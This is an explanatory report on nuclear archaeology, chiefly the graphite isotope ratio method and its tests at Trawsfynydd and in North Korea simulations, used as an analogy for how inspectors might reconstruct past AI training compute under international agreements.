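# Nuclear archaeology and physical forensics for reconstructing past AI compute use

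## What has to be reconstructed, and why written records are not enough

Nuclear archaeology is the reconstruction of a state's past production of plutonium and enriched uranium from physical evidence and records. Inspectors take samples from old reactors, enrichment plants and waste stores, measure how years of operation have changed them, and calculate how much material the plants must have made. *Nuclear Archaeology* (Fetter, 1993) presented it as a new field when the United States and Russia had just agreed to cut their arsenals from about 50,000 warheads to fewer than 10,000. Several states with smaller programmes had also abandoned efforts to build a bomb.

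Disarmament of this kind starts with a state declaring what it produced. An inspector who was not there when the reactors ran then has to judge whether anything is missing from the declaration. Fetter wrote that a government might keep back enough material for a dozen bombs, and that the fear of this alone might delay disarmament by every other state.

Artificial intelligence raises a similar problem. If governments agree to limit or disclose their largest AI training runs, each will want to know what the others have already done, because a trained model is a computer file that remains usable long after the training run ends. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides the inspector's task into checking that the declared uses of AI chips are accurate and checking that no large use has gone undeclared, whether in a known data center or a secret one. The technical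 methods it proposes require equipment in or beside the chips while a computation runs. For years before anyone installed such equipment, an inspector has only records, staff testimony, intelligence reports and any surviving physical evidence.

### How states make fissile material

Fissile materials can sustain the explosive chain reaction in a nuclear weapon, and they are the hardest and most expensive part of a weapon to make. The two that matter are highly enriched uranium and plutonium.

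Uranium has several isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.71 per cent uranium-235. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 by passing the uranium through a long series of stages, each of which separates the two isotopes slightly. Ordinary nuclear power stations use low-enriched uranium with 2 to 4 per cent uranium-235, while weapons typically use uranium with about 93 per cent. The uranium left over from enrichment, which has lost most of its uranium-235, is called tails.

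Reactors make plutonium from uranium. The uranium fuel sits inside a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons and so makes them more likely to react. Some of the neutrons enter uranium-238 nuclei, which turn into plutonium-239 over the following days. According to Fetter, each split nucleus releases about 2.4 neutrons, of which one causes the next fission, about one goes into making plutonium, and 0.4 are lost. A reactor therefore makes roughly one gram of plutonium for every megawatt of heat sustained for a day. Running at 100 megawatts for 90 days, it makes about 9 kilograms, which the operators must extract chemically from the spent fuel, a step known as reprocessing.

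That rate follows from the physics of fission, and an operator has limited room to change it. Anyone who knows how much heat a production reactor generated over its life can estimate how much plutonium it could have made. But the heat total is hard to learn from an operator who may want to conceal it.

### Fetter's argument about records

Fetter proposes that inspectors start by asking for a detailed production history and comparing it with the original operating logs: how much fuel went into the reactor and when, how enriched it was, how much of it burned, how much power the reactor produced, and the coolant's flow rate and temperature. Other organisations hold figures that ought to agree with these. Mines and mills have records of how much uranium they supplied, fuel factories have records of how much they processed, and an enrichment plant's electricity use should be consistent with its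 declared output.

People can falsify any record. A consistent operating history is hard to invent, but Fetter thought that a group with intimate knowledge of the plant could do it. For example, a state that had secretly extracted a small amount of plutonium could hide the spent fuel and the reprocessing, then write a consistent history in which the reactor reached its present condition on its original fuel. A state that had made highly enriched uranium could keep its records consistent by claiming to have made low-enriched uranium instead, in an amount that would have used the same natural uranium and enrichment effort.

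An inspector can confirm a facility's design, but the design doesn't establish what the facility produced, because the same facility could have been operated in many ways. By Fetter's figures, 1,000 kilograms of tails containing 0.2 per cent uranium-235 could be left over from making either 5.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium or 220 kilograms of reactor fuel.

Old logs are usually on paper, and a laboratory can detect forgeries by comparing the fibres, ink, pen marks and signatures with samples of known date. These tests cannot show that a genuine log was wrong from the start because the clerk made a mistake or followed orders to lie. Recent logs are weaker evidence still. In most of the states that worried inspectors in 1993, Fetter expected the operating history to be stored in computer files, which their owners could alter easily and without detection.

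He expected most declarations to be honest and thought that consistent, authentic records would show this. He reserved physical evidence for cases where studying the records left doubts unresolved or increased them.

An AI data center is at the weak end of this scale from its first day. Its history consists of job schedules, chip readings, bills and meter logs, all of them computer files and most of them held by the party whose account is in question. Cryptography can partly remedy this. An operator can deposit a short digital fingerprint of each log with an outsider at the time of writing, and a log that someone later alters will no longer match. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists audit trails that are hard to falsify among the options for checking AI developers, but also warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. Fingerprints can help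 verify past computing only if somebody deposited them at the time. A matching fingerprint proves that nobody has changed the file since then but, like ink analysis, cannot show whether the file was true.

### Accelerators, training and compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a program combines with an input, such as text, to produce an output. Training sets the parameters by running data through the model, measuring the error in the output, adjusting the parameters slightly, and repeating this for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. Both consist mostly of multiplications and additions, and developers run them on accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as NVIDIA's data center GPUs or Google's TPUs.

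Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that such chips do over a period, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training Grok 4, a model xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which made it the largest training run known at the time.

Compute is the input to an AI model that most closely resembles fissile material. In explaining why they would have inspectors account for compute, Baker and colleagues point out that data and algorithms fit on a few disks and that electricity has many other uses. Large amounts of compute require thousands of specialised chips in buildings that are hard to hide. Even so, outsiders know little about how companies divide it up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) offers only estimates of how much compute the largest developers use for research, training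 and inference, even though those companies work in the open.

Four quantities determine the total:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the chip's theoretical maximum number of operations per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a workload achieves; chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, as one of two ways a developer may estimate its own model's training compute. The other starts from the size of the model and of its training data. The Commission asks for an estimate accurate to within 30 per cent. An outsider working from physical remains years later is unlikely to be more accurate than the Commission requires the developer to be.

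Honest developers may also count different things than inspectors do. The European Commission lets developers leave out failed experiments, tests of the finished model, and recomputation, which means calculating intermediate results a second time to save memory. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a developer that left out only recomputation might declare a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips had done 1.5 × 10^25. Any wear or heat in the hardware would reflect the larger number.

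### A 100-megawatt site for 90 days

An example in round numbers shows how electricity enters the calculation. Suppose a data center draws 100 megawatts and, because of cooling and power-supply losses, needs 1.2 units of power for every unit that reaches the computing equipment. That leaves about 83.3 megawatts for the equipment. If each accelerator, with its share of the surrounding processors and network gear, needs 1.4 kilowatts, the site can run about 59,500 of them. If each has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, close to that of NVIDIA's H100, and a utilisation of 40 per cent, together they do about 2.4 × 10^19 operations per second. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the site would use 216 gigawatt-hours of electricity and perform about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, a little over a third of the estimate for Grok 4.

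The chip count is realistic. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data center that draws 150 megawatts and holds about 83,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 accelerators. Scaled down to 100 megawatts, the site would hold about 55,000. Meta budgets 49.2 kilowatts for each rack of 36 accelerators, or 1.37 kilowatts per accelerator.

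The speed depends on the chip's generation and on the length of the numbers it works with. Shorter numbers are less precise but allow faster arithmetic. NVIDIA puts 40,000 of its current Rubin accelerators in a 100-megawatt site and quotes a different peak speed for each number format. The table assumes 90 days and 40 per cent utilisation in every row. Utilisation in practice may well be lower for the short formats, so the figures in the last two rows may be too high.

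| 100 MW site, 90 days, 40% utilisation | Accelerators | Peak speed of each (operations per second) | Total compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-number example | 59,500 | 1 × 10^15 | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| Rubin, 16-bit numbers | 40,000 | 4 × 10^15 | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| Rubin, 8-bit numbers | 40,000 | 17.5 × 10^15 | 2.2 × 10^27 |
| Rubin, 4-bit numbers | 40,000 | 35 × 10^15 | 4.4 × 10^27 |

For the same power and running time, the amount of computation a data center performs varies by a factor of more than 20. A 100-megawatt reactor, by contrast, produces about 9 kilograms of plutonium in 90 days whether it was completed in 1950 or 1990. An inspector who knows exactly how much electricity a data center used must still establish which chips it held and how the software used them. The European Commission counts all operations equally, regardless of how many bits each number has, so the choice of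 number format directly affects the total a developer must report.

Utilisation is harder to recover than either, because a change in it leaves the equipment and the dates the same. If the site in the first row had reached 20 per cent utilisation instead of 40, it would have done half the work, about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, with the same chips in the same building over the same 90 days, and its electricity use would have fallen by much less than half. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) measured the power draw of six types of GPU in almost 3,000 short training runs, each on a single chip. An NVIDIA A100 drew an average of 307 watts at 28.1 per cent utilisation and still drew 189 watts at 0.4 per cent. The paper's linear fit to the A100 data rises by 4.49 watts per percentage point, which implies that halving utilisation from 28 to 14 per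 cent would reduce the chip's power draw by about 63 watts, or a fifth.

A difference of a fifth is visible on a meter if the inspector knows what the reading should have been, which requires knowing the workload. Enskat and Wiesner could predict a chip's power to within about 1 per cent when they fitted a separate line for each number format and each batch size (the number of examples the chip processes at once). With a single line per type of chip, the typical error was around 10 per cent.

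The operator can also close the gap on purpose. Power draw at Meta's site used to swing sharply as thousands of chips paused together to exchange data, and such swings endanger the electrical equipment and the grid. To prevent these swings, Ardestani and colleagues filled the pauses with dummy calculations that can draw nearly 800 watts per accelerator. A state could run the same kind of program to make a half-idle site look busy, or to keep the site's electricity bill almost level while the real work rose and fell.

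Forging a data center's records is easier than forging nuclear records, which in Fetter's example meant reconciling fuel deliveries, coolant temperatures and mining records. If the example site ran at 40 per cent utilisation and its owner declares 20, the declaration omits half the computing. That half amounts to a hidden run, meaning a large training run left out of a declaration, of about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The chip purchases and dates can all be genuine. Low utilisation can also have an innocent explanation, because a chip serving users one word at a time spends much of its effort moving data and does little arithmetic for the power it draws. An owner could therefore declare training as inference, much as a state could declare weapons-grade uranium as reactor fuel.

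Nuclear inspectors can check a reactor's past output even if its logs are forged. The reactor's graphite blocks stay in place for its whole life, and the neutrons that make plutonium in the fuel also alter impurities in the graphite, by an amount that grows with the reactor's output. An inspector can cut a sample and measure the change. For AI, the question is whether computing leaves a similar physical record in the chips, the power equipment, the building or the trained model.

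## How irradiated graphite shows a reactor's lifetime plutonium output

The core of a graphite-moderated reactor is a stack of graphite blocks with parallel channels running through it. *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer* (Gesh, 2004) describes cores with up to 2,000 channels, each about 6 metres long, which together hold 50 to 200 tonnes of uranium. Operators load metal fuel rods into the channels, run the reactor for months or years, then send the rods for reprocessing and load fresh ones. They may do this many times over the life of the graphite.

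Even highly purified graphite contains a few parts per million of other elements, and neutrons turn some of these impurity atoms into different isotopes. The number that changes depends on the graphite's exposure to neutrons.

Fluence measures this exposure as the total number of neutrons that have passed through a square centimetre of material over its life. The fluence in the graphite beside a channel is proportional to the number of fissions in all the fuel the channel ever held, and so to the plutonium made there. An inspector can determine the fluence from a fingertip-sized piece of graphite, without knowing how often the operators changed the fuel.

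### Fetter's long-lived radionuclides

Fetter proposed looking for radioactive isotopes that neutrons had created in the permanent parts of the reactor. If a sample contains Nx atoms of a parent isotope and has received a fluence Φ, the number of new atoms is roughly

Ny ≈ Nx σ Φ

Here σ is the cross-section, the effective area that one nucleus presents to a passing neutron. Many isotopes have cross-sections of around 10^-24 square centimetres, so 10^21 neutrons per square centimetre convert only about one parent atom in a thousand. The formula holds as long as that fraction is small and few of the new atoms decay before inspection.

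Few isotopes are suitable. Fetter wanted a half-life of at least 100 years, so that the amount would depend on how many neutrons had passed through the graphite and not on when. He excluded isotopes that are common in nature and noble gases, which tend to escape from solids. He also excluded anything the fuel contains or produces, because a leaking fuel rod could contaminate the graphite. The isotope also had to be one that slow neutrons can make from an element found in nature. Of the 67 radioactive isotopes that are absent from nature and live long enough, ten met the other criteria.

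Carbon-14, one of the ten, is hard to interpret because neutrons make it from nitrogen as well as from carbon-13. Just 8 parts per million of nitrogen yield as much carbon-14 as all the carbon-13 in the graphite. The amount of nitrogen in a core varies over the reactor's life, so very different fluences could produce the same carbon-14 reading. Fetter preferred calcium-41 and nickel-59, each of which comes almost entirely from a single reaction.

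He expected the estimate of plutonium production to be accurate to about 10 per cent. Laboratories could measure the isotopes and their cross-sections to within a few per cent, but errors in the operating record, the reactor's design data and the computer model would add to the measurement error.

The formula also requires Nx, the amount of the parent element in the piece of graphite the inspector has cut. Fetter lists calcium concentrations from 0.13 to 210 parts per million in graphite from Hanford, the site of the first American production reactors, so an average for the reactor would be useless.

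### From amounts to ratios

The US government funded a nuclear archaeology programme at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) from 1992 to 1998. Wood, Reid and colleagues (2002) recall in *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* that by the second year most of the money was going into a single method for graphite reactors. PNNL had first considered measuring how much an impurity's concentration had changed since the reactor was new. Reid, Morgan and colleagues (1999) explain in *Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Development Report* that this failed because impurity levels differ between manufacturers, between batches, and even between two spots in the same block, so nobody can tell how much of the impurity a given sample contained at the start.

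The graphite isotope ratio method (GIRM) avoids this problem by comparing two isotopes of the same element. Manufacturing removes both isotopes almost equally, so a block with a hundred times as much boron as its neighbour still starts with the same ratio of boron-10 to boron-11. The inspector measures change from that natural ratio.

Boron gives the simplest calculation. Natural boron is 19.9 per cent boron-10 and 80.1 per cent boron-11, a ratio of 0.248. Boron-10 absorbs slow neutrons very readily and splits into lithium-7 and helium, while boron-11 hardly absorbs them at all. Each small addition to the fluence, dΦ, therefore removes a fixed fraction of whatever boron-10 remains:

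dN₁₀ = −σ N₁₀ dΦ

Adding up these losses over the life of the reactor gives an exponential decline in boron-10. Dividing by the amount of boron-11, which stays constant, gives the ratio R that a laboratory can measure:

R = R₀ exp(−σΦ), and therefore Φ = ln(R₀ / R) / σ

The original quantity of boron has cancelled out. The inspector needs only the natural ratio R₀, the measured ratio R and the cross-section.

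Gesh calculates the neutron fluence for BEPO, an early British research reactor. A graphite sample from the most heavily irradiated part of the core had a boron ratio of 0.0261, about a tenth of the natural value of 0.248. The natural logarithm of 0.248 / 0.0261 is 2.25. Dividing this by the cross-section of boron-10 at that graphite's temperature, about 2.83 × 10^-21 square centimetres, gives a fluence of 8 × 10^20 neutrons per square centimetre. The published peak value for BEPO is 1 × 10^21, and a full computer calculation from the measured ratios gives about the same. The hand calculation, which uses one average cross-section for neutrons of many different energies, is therefore about a fifth too low.

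The same formula shows where boron is useful. The figures below use the BEPO cross-section throughout.

| Fluence (neutrons per square centimetre) | σΦ | Boron-10 remaining | Boron-10/boron-11 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.248 |
| 10^19 | 0.028 | 97% | 0.241 |
| 10^20 | 0.28 | 75% | 0.187 |
| 10^21 | 2.8 | 6% | 0.015 |
| 10^22 | 28 | practically none | 10^-13 |

At a fluence of 10^19 the ratio has barely changed, so a small laboratory error in measuring it causes a large error in the estimated fluence. *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology* (de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, 2021) quantifies this with a sensitivity factor, the percentage by which the ratio changes when the fluence changes by 1 per cent. For boron the factor equals σΦ. Dividing the laboratory's percentage error by this factor gives the percentage error in the fluence. A 1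 per cent error in the ratio becomes a 35 per cent error in fluence at 10^19, but less than half of 1 per cent in the BEPO sample. At 10^22 the sensitivity is higher still, but there is no boron-10 left to measure.

### Choosing the element

An inspector therefore needs a rough idea of the reactor's power and years of operation before choosing which impurity to measure. Reid and colleagues note that in a high-power reactor such as those at Hanford, boron-10 falls below measurable levels within a few years. Titanium-48, which becomes titanium-49 when it absorbs a slow neutron, is several hundred times less likely than boron-10 to absorb one, so the ratio of the two titanium isotopes changes slowly enough to cover decades of operation. The table below lists the most useful elements as Gesh sorts them, with a last column added for the main difficulty with each.

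| Element in the graphite | Isotopes compared | Suitable fluence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boron | 10 and 11 | Low | Disappears at high fluence; common in the environment |
| Lithium | 6 and 7 | Low to intermediate | Neutrons also make lithium-7 from boron |
| Titanium | 48 and 49 | Intermediate to high | Very scarce in some purified graphite |
| Uranium | 235, 236 and 238 | Low to high | Stray uranium at nuclear sites |
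| Plutonium | 239, 240, 241 and 242 | Low to high | Plutonium-241 decays within decades |

Lithium is the least dependable of these. *Verification of Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Combined With Polynomial Regression* (Kim, Han et al., 2021) points out that lithium's isotope ratio depends on how much boron the graphite contained when new, and ratios are meant to make that kind of information unnecessary. Lithium is also so light that manufacturing can shift its natural ratio.

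Reactor graphite contains a few parts per billion of uranium. Neutrons use up its uranium-235, create uranium-236, which natural uranium lacks, and turn some of its uranium-238 into plutonium. This one impurity therefore supplies half a dozen isotope ratios, each of which gives a separate estimate of the fluence.

Reid and colleagues tested whether a laboratory could measure such small amounts. They sealed ten pieces of unused Hanford graphite in five capsules and irradiated them in the University of Missouri's research reactor, aiming for fluences from 2 × 10^19 to 10 × 10^19. Small cobalt and silver wires in each capsule recorded the actual fluence, which was about 1.7 times what the reactor's operators had reported. The uranium ratios agreed well with a computer model of the reactor, and the laboratory errors were below 3 per cent.

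Two of the ten samples gave results that made no sense, even when the team remeasured one. Uranium from the building where the graphite had been stored had contaminated them, and machining their surfaces had not removed it. The team based its conclusions on the other eight. It recognised the bad samples because it knew what they should have shown, but an inspector at a foreign reactor would have to rely on disagreement between elements or between neighbouring samples.

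### From a graphite sample to a reactor total

To collect samples, a team lowers a cutting tool down an empty fuel channel and drills small plugs out of the wall, a technique called trepanning. Gesh gives a typical plug size of 1 centimetre across and 2 centimetres long. Each plug's position matters because the neutron flux varies across the core.

*Trepanning Graphite Samples at a Shutdown Magnox Reactor* (Bowerman, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) describes a joint American and British exercise at Trawsfynydd, a closed nuclear power station in north Wales. In the summer of 2022 the team cut 48 samples from four channels of Reactor 1, half for a new GIRM analysis and half to help plan the reactor's dismantling. The cutting tool worked 12 to 20 metres below the floor, and the team had to know each sample's position to within 6 millimetres. The team averaged 3.5 samples a day. The visit took five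 weeks, including unpacking and repacking four shipping containers of equipment, so sampling on this scale requires the host's full cooperation.

Chemists first clean the graphite's surface, because boron and lithium are everywhere in the environment and leaking fuel may have left uranium and plutonium on the channel wall. They vacuum the surface, blast it with frozen carbon dioxide or etch it with plasma. They then use a mass spectrometer, which gives atoms an electric charge and sorts them by mass. For boron, an ion beam can knock atoms directly off the surface, leaving the sample almost intact. For titanium, uranium and plutonium, the chemists burn the graphite to ash in pure oxygen, dissolve the ash in acid and separate out each element before measuring it. Wood and colleagues report that this gave ratios accurate to between a few tenths of 1 per cent and 1 per cent from as little as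 100 nanograms of material.

Analysts then convert each ratio into an amount of plutonium. They model a unit cell, made up of one fuel channel and the graphite around it, and assume that identical cells surround it. A reactor physics program calculates how many neutrons of each energy reach every part of the cell, then tracks how the fuel and graphite change together as the simulated reactor runs. This gives a curve that links the isotope ratio at the sampling point to the grams of plutonium made in each centimetre of fuel beside it. At BEPO, the boron and uranium measurements both gave estimates of about 0.16 grams per centimetre. Two laboratories had measured the boron independently, and the agreement between boron and uranium makes it less likely that contamination of either element explains the result.

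Analysts can't sample every part of a core with hundreds of channels, so the final step is to estimate the values where no samples were taken. Neutrons escape through the core's outer surfaces, so the flux falls smoothly from the middle to the edge, where it is about a quarter as high. Analysts fit smooth three-dimensional curves, usually cosines, to the local values, giving more weight to the more certain samples. They then multiply the average from this fit by the total length of fuel to get the reactor's lifetime output.

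The fitting also averages out random errors, though not errors that push every sample the same way. In an illustration with made-up data, Gesh gives each point an error of up to 10 per cent and recovers the true curve to within 1 per cent. In *Estimation procedures and error analysis for inferring the total plutonium* (2006), Heasler, Burr and colleagues add the shape predicted by a model of the whole core to the set of curves. This improves the fit if the operating history is well known, and the general curves can still be used if it is not.

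### The blind test at Trawsfynydd

PNNL carried out the first full-scale test of GIRM between 1995 and 1997, on Trawsfynydd's other reactor, Unit II. Both are Magnox reactors, a British type that uses natural uranium fuel and carbon dioxide coolant. Nuclear Electric, the operator, provided design data, operating conditions and the fuel loading history but withheld its plutonium records. *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate* presents the estimate PNNL made without them. The reactor had run at fairly high power for many years, so PNNL chose titanium and measured its isotope ratios in samples from 90 places in the core.

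Wood and colleagues estimated 3.63 tonnes of plutonium, with a standard error of 5.2 per cent, or about 190 kilograms. Nuclear Electric's figure, based on records from reprocessing the fuel, differed by less than 0.3 per cent, or about 11 kilograms.

The close match was partly luck. If errors follow a bell curve, a method with a standard error of 5.2 per cent will land within 0.3 per cent of the truth about one time in twenty. PNNL may also have overestimated its error. Nuclear Electric's records were an imperfect standard for comparison, because operators typically know their own plutonium production only to within several per cent, according to Fetter. Titanium was so scarce that the measurements were biased, and PNNL had to correct them with special statistical techniques. The test is good evidence that GIRM can be accurate to about 5 per cent when an honest operator supplies the design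 and fuel data, but one reactor is too few to support a claim of 0.3 per cent.

A lifetime total also does not show how the reactor was operated. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) notes that GIRM needs extra information to distinguish fuel histories that reach the same burn-up, the energy released per tonne of fuel. The history matters because weapons designers prefer plutonium from fuel that spent only a short time in the reactor.

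Rademacher and Göttsche (2024), in *Forensic Measurements for Nuclear Archaeology*, returned to Trawsfynydd to see whether graphite could reveal some of this history. They simulated the reactor under many possible histories and picked out isotope ratios that respond to factors such as its power level or years of operation. They used Bayesian inference, which weights each possible history by how well it predicts the ratios found in the graphite. Because a full reactor simulation is too slow to repeat for every history, they trained a fast statistical approximation of it.

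Such an approach can work only if some ratios depend on more than fluence. Ratios involving plutonium-241 are one example. It decays with a half-life of 14.4 years, so the amount left in the graphite depends on when the neutrons arrived as well as how many there were. This complicates estimates of total output, but Gesh suggests that it could serve as a check on the dates an operator has declared.

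### Simulations of North Korea's reactor

The small graphite reactor at Yongbyon, which produced the plutonium for North Korea's weapons, is a natural candidate for GIRM. Researchers don't have graphite from its core, so they have tried the method on computer models.

Kang (2011), in *Using the Graphite Isotope Ratio Method to Verify the DPRK's Plutonium-Production Declaration*, treated boron ratios that a South Korean institute had calculated for 200 points in a quarter of the core as if they were laboratory results. The unit-cell curve and the fitting procedure gave a total of 42.84 kilograms of plutonium, 1.1 per cent more than the 42.39 kilograms in the institute's own model.

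Kim and colleagues did a similar exercise with the design of Britain's Calder Hall reactor, on which North Korea is thought to have based its own reactor. With 140 sampling points, the typical error over 4,250 days of simulated operation was 2.2 per cent, and the largest was an underestimate of 4.5 per cent at the end. Near the top and bottom of the core, the method overestimated production by as much as 8.5 per cent because the unit-cell model ignores the extra graphite there, which reflects neutrons back and changes their energies.

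Both exercises used ratios free of laboratory error and contamination, so their errors of 1 to 5 per cent come only from simplifying the reactor and estimating values between samples. Measuring real graphite would add other errors.

De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt asked how much laboratory error an inspector could tolerate. They estimated from public information on when the reactor ran that it had made 77 kilograms of plutonium by 2020, give or take 9.9 kilograms because its power and how much of the time it operated are uncertain. They assume that a North Korean weapon uses 5 kilograms or less, so the estimate could be off by about two weapons' worth of plutonium in either direction. A 1 per cent error in the boron ratio would shift the total by only 0.6 kilograms. The same error in the ratio of two samarium isotopes would shift it by 5.6 kilograms, because that ratio changes little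 with fluence.

These figures leave out errors in the reactor model and in the assumed operating conditions. If the overall error were 5.2 per cent, as PNNL calculated for Trawsfynydd, it would come to 4 kilograms. Graphite samples could then narrow the present range by more than half, but an inspector still could not rule out hidden plutonium amounting to nearly one weapon's worth.

### Sources of error

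Wood and colleagues break down the expected error for a Russian production reactor. An early PNNL study estimated a standard error of 7 per cent, assuming about 30 well-placed samples and very little knowledge of how the reactor operated. A later calculation with more realistic assumptions reduced this to 2.55 per cent, mostly because of better knowledge of operating conditions. Uncertainty about the graphite's temperature, for example, contributes 3 per cent if inspectors know it only to within a range of 400 degrees Celsius, but 0.3 per cent if the range is 40 degrees. Records are therefore useful even to an inspector who has physical samples, but some records at Russian sites have been lost or destroyed.

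The largest source of uncertainty in the later calculation is the nuclear cross-sections, at 2.4 per cent. This limits what inspectors can gain by checking many reactors. Wood and colleagues calculate that independent estimates for all 13 Russian production reactors, each with an uncertainty of 5 per cent, would give a national total with an uncertainty of 1.4 per cent, but they accept that the estimates would not be fully independent. An error in the titanium cross-section would skew the estimates in the same direction at every reactor where inspectors rely on titanium, so checking more of those reactors would not correct it.

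GIRM also measures how much plutonium the reactor made, but inspectors want to know how much the state extracted. Reprocessing recovers between 95 and 99 per cent of the plutonium, and Hanford's experience suggests that an uncertainty of 1 to 2 per cent is very hard to remove. More precise graphite measurements would bring little benefit beyond that point.

Accidents and repairs can make graphite samples misleading. Operators of Russian reactors lined the fuel channels with replaceable graphite sleeves about a centimetre thick, and a sample from a recent sleeve would reflect only part of the reactor's life. Inspectors can avoid this by cutting several centimetres into the permanent block. Water leaks are a bigger problem because they add fresh impurities with natural isotope ratios, which make the affected graphite look as though it has received fewer neutrons than it has.

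A small amount of new boron can cause a large error because little of the original boron-10 remains. If water had carried new boron into the BEPO sample equal to 5 per cent of what the graphite originally held, the measured ratio would have risen from 0.0261 to 0.0367, and the formula would have given a fluence 15 per cent too low.

### Plutonium or tritium

A reactor's spare neutrons can turn uranium into plutonium, or turn lithium into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that boosts the yield of nuclear weapons. Fetter considered plutonium and tritium production virtually impossible to tell apart from fluence alone. Even with a perfect measurement of fluence, an inspector can confirm only that the declared amounts of both are consistent with the neutrons available.

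A dishonest state could exploit this by declaring more tritium than it made. Making an atom of either material takes one neutron, but a plutonium-239 atom weighs about 80 times as much as a tritium atom. Declaring an extra 100 grams of tritium would therefore account for the neutrons used to make about 8 kilograms of plutonium.

The problem can also arise in graphite reactors, though Fetter thought it would arise mainly in heavy-water reactors. In *Nuclear Archaeology to Distinguish Plutonium and Tritium Production Modes in Heavy-Water Reactors*, de Troullioud de Lanversin, Göttsche and Glaser (2018) list Britain and China among the states that have made tritium in graphite reactors, and consider it possible that North Korea has done so at Yongbyon. Their simulations of heavy-water reactors suggest a partial remedy, which is to measure the isotope ratios of hafnium and tungsten. Uranium and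 lithium targets absorb neutrons of different energies, so the mix of neutron energies in the core depends on which target is used, and the isotope ratios change with that mix. If a state declared 300 days of tritium production but made plutonium throughout, one hafnium ratio would be 31 per cent lower than expected. Reid and colleagues list both elements among the impurities in reactor graphite, but the test has not yet been shown to work in graphite.

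### Whether an operator could forge the trace

Gesh calls the method resistant to tampering because only neutrons can change the isotope ratios. That is true of atoms already in the graphite. Heat, chemicals and time don't turn titanium-48 into titanium-49, and once neutrons have done so, no operator can reverse the change.

However, anyone who adds atoms to a sample can change the ratio an inspector measures. A leak makes BEPO graphite look 15 per cent less irradiated, and someone could produce the same effect deliberately. Adding natural boron lowers the estimate, which is what a state with hidden plutonium would want.

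Making the forgery convincing would be much harder. The operator would have to get boron too deep into the blocks for surface cleaning to remove, and add it in proportion to the boron already at each point, so that the false values still declined smoothly from the centre of the core to the edge. Titanium and uranium would also have to give the same false fluence, and each would need a different dose. Reid and colleagues value uranium partly because its many ratios make such deception harder. Inspectors get this protection only if they measure several elements, so a test that relied on titanium alone, as at Trawsfynydd, would be easier for a hostile operator to defeat.

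### Five conditions for a good trace

A trace is a lasting physical change caused by the activity an inspector wants to reconstruct. Irradiated graphite is a good trace because it meets five conditions, none of which is specific to reactors.

1. The trace accumulates without fading. Every neutron that an impurity atom absorbs adds to the change, and stable isotopes preserve it indefinitely. Bowerman and colleagues were able to sample Trawsfynydd 32 years after the station stopped operating.

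2. It has a known starting state. Natural isotope ratios vary slightly with geology, but de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt consider the variation negligible beside the other errors.

3. It has one cause. PNNL ruled out carbon as an indicator because the carbon in a core can come from nitrogen or from carbon dioxide coolant as well as from the original graphite.

4. It stays in place. PNNL rejected control rods and coolant pipes because operators routinely replace them. Even graphite can fail this condition once a reactor is taken apart: the isotope ratios survive, but inspectors no longer know where in the core each block sat. Nuclear Engineering International's *Trawsfynydd prepares for reactor dismantling* reports that the Welsh site is now approaching that stage.

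5. It converts to output by a known law. Absorption follows the exponential formula, and reactor physics links fluence to grams of plutonium. Neutrons also wear out reactor materials by knocking atoms out of position, and this damage grows with fluence too. Fetter preferred to count isotopes because the damage is a less accurate guide to how many neutrons caused it.

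## Evidence from other reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing waste

Many states have made fissile material without a graphite reactor, and uranium enrichment does not involve a reactor. In those cases inspectors can examine the metal inside other types of reactor, the depleted uranium from enrichment, the plastic seals in an enrichment plant, or the radioactive liquid waste from reprocessing. Operators can move, mix or replace most of these materials. Göttsche notes in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* (2024) that most of the proposed measurements still need validation.

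### Heavy-water reactors

Israel, India and Pakistan relied more on heavy-water reactors than the older nuclear powers did. The moderator in these reactors is water whose hydrogen atoms each have an extra neutron. Inspectors can learn little from this water because operators can drain and replace it. *Nuclear Archaeology for Heavy-Water-Moderated Plutonium Production Reactors* (Gasner and Glaser, 2011) proposes sampling the calandria, the metal vessel that holds the water. The fuel sits in tubes that pass through this vessel, so inspectors could take metal from close to the fuel at many places in the core.

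Gasner and Glaser tested the idea on a computer model of NRX, a Canadian reactor that started up in 1947. India copied NRX to build CIRUS, which produced the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test, and Pakistan's first reactor at Khushab is reportedly similar. The calandria in such a reactor is usually made of an aluminium alloy, which contains plenty of impurities. An old sample of nuclear-grade aluminium contained 200 parts per million of titanium, which was scarce in the graphite at Trawsfynydd.

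The metal can receive far more neutrons than graphite does, so boron-10 disappears too early to be useful. Gasner and Glaser suggest using isotope ratios of titanium, nickel, calcium and chlorine instead. Some of these ratios involve an isotope that neutrons both create and destroy. Such a ratio rises and then falls, and near the peak even a large change in fluence barely alters it. The cross-sections of chlorine-36, calcium-41 and nickel-63 are also poorly known. This is a serious drawback because cross-sections are already the largest source of error for graphite.

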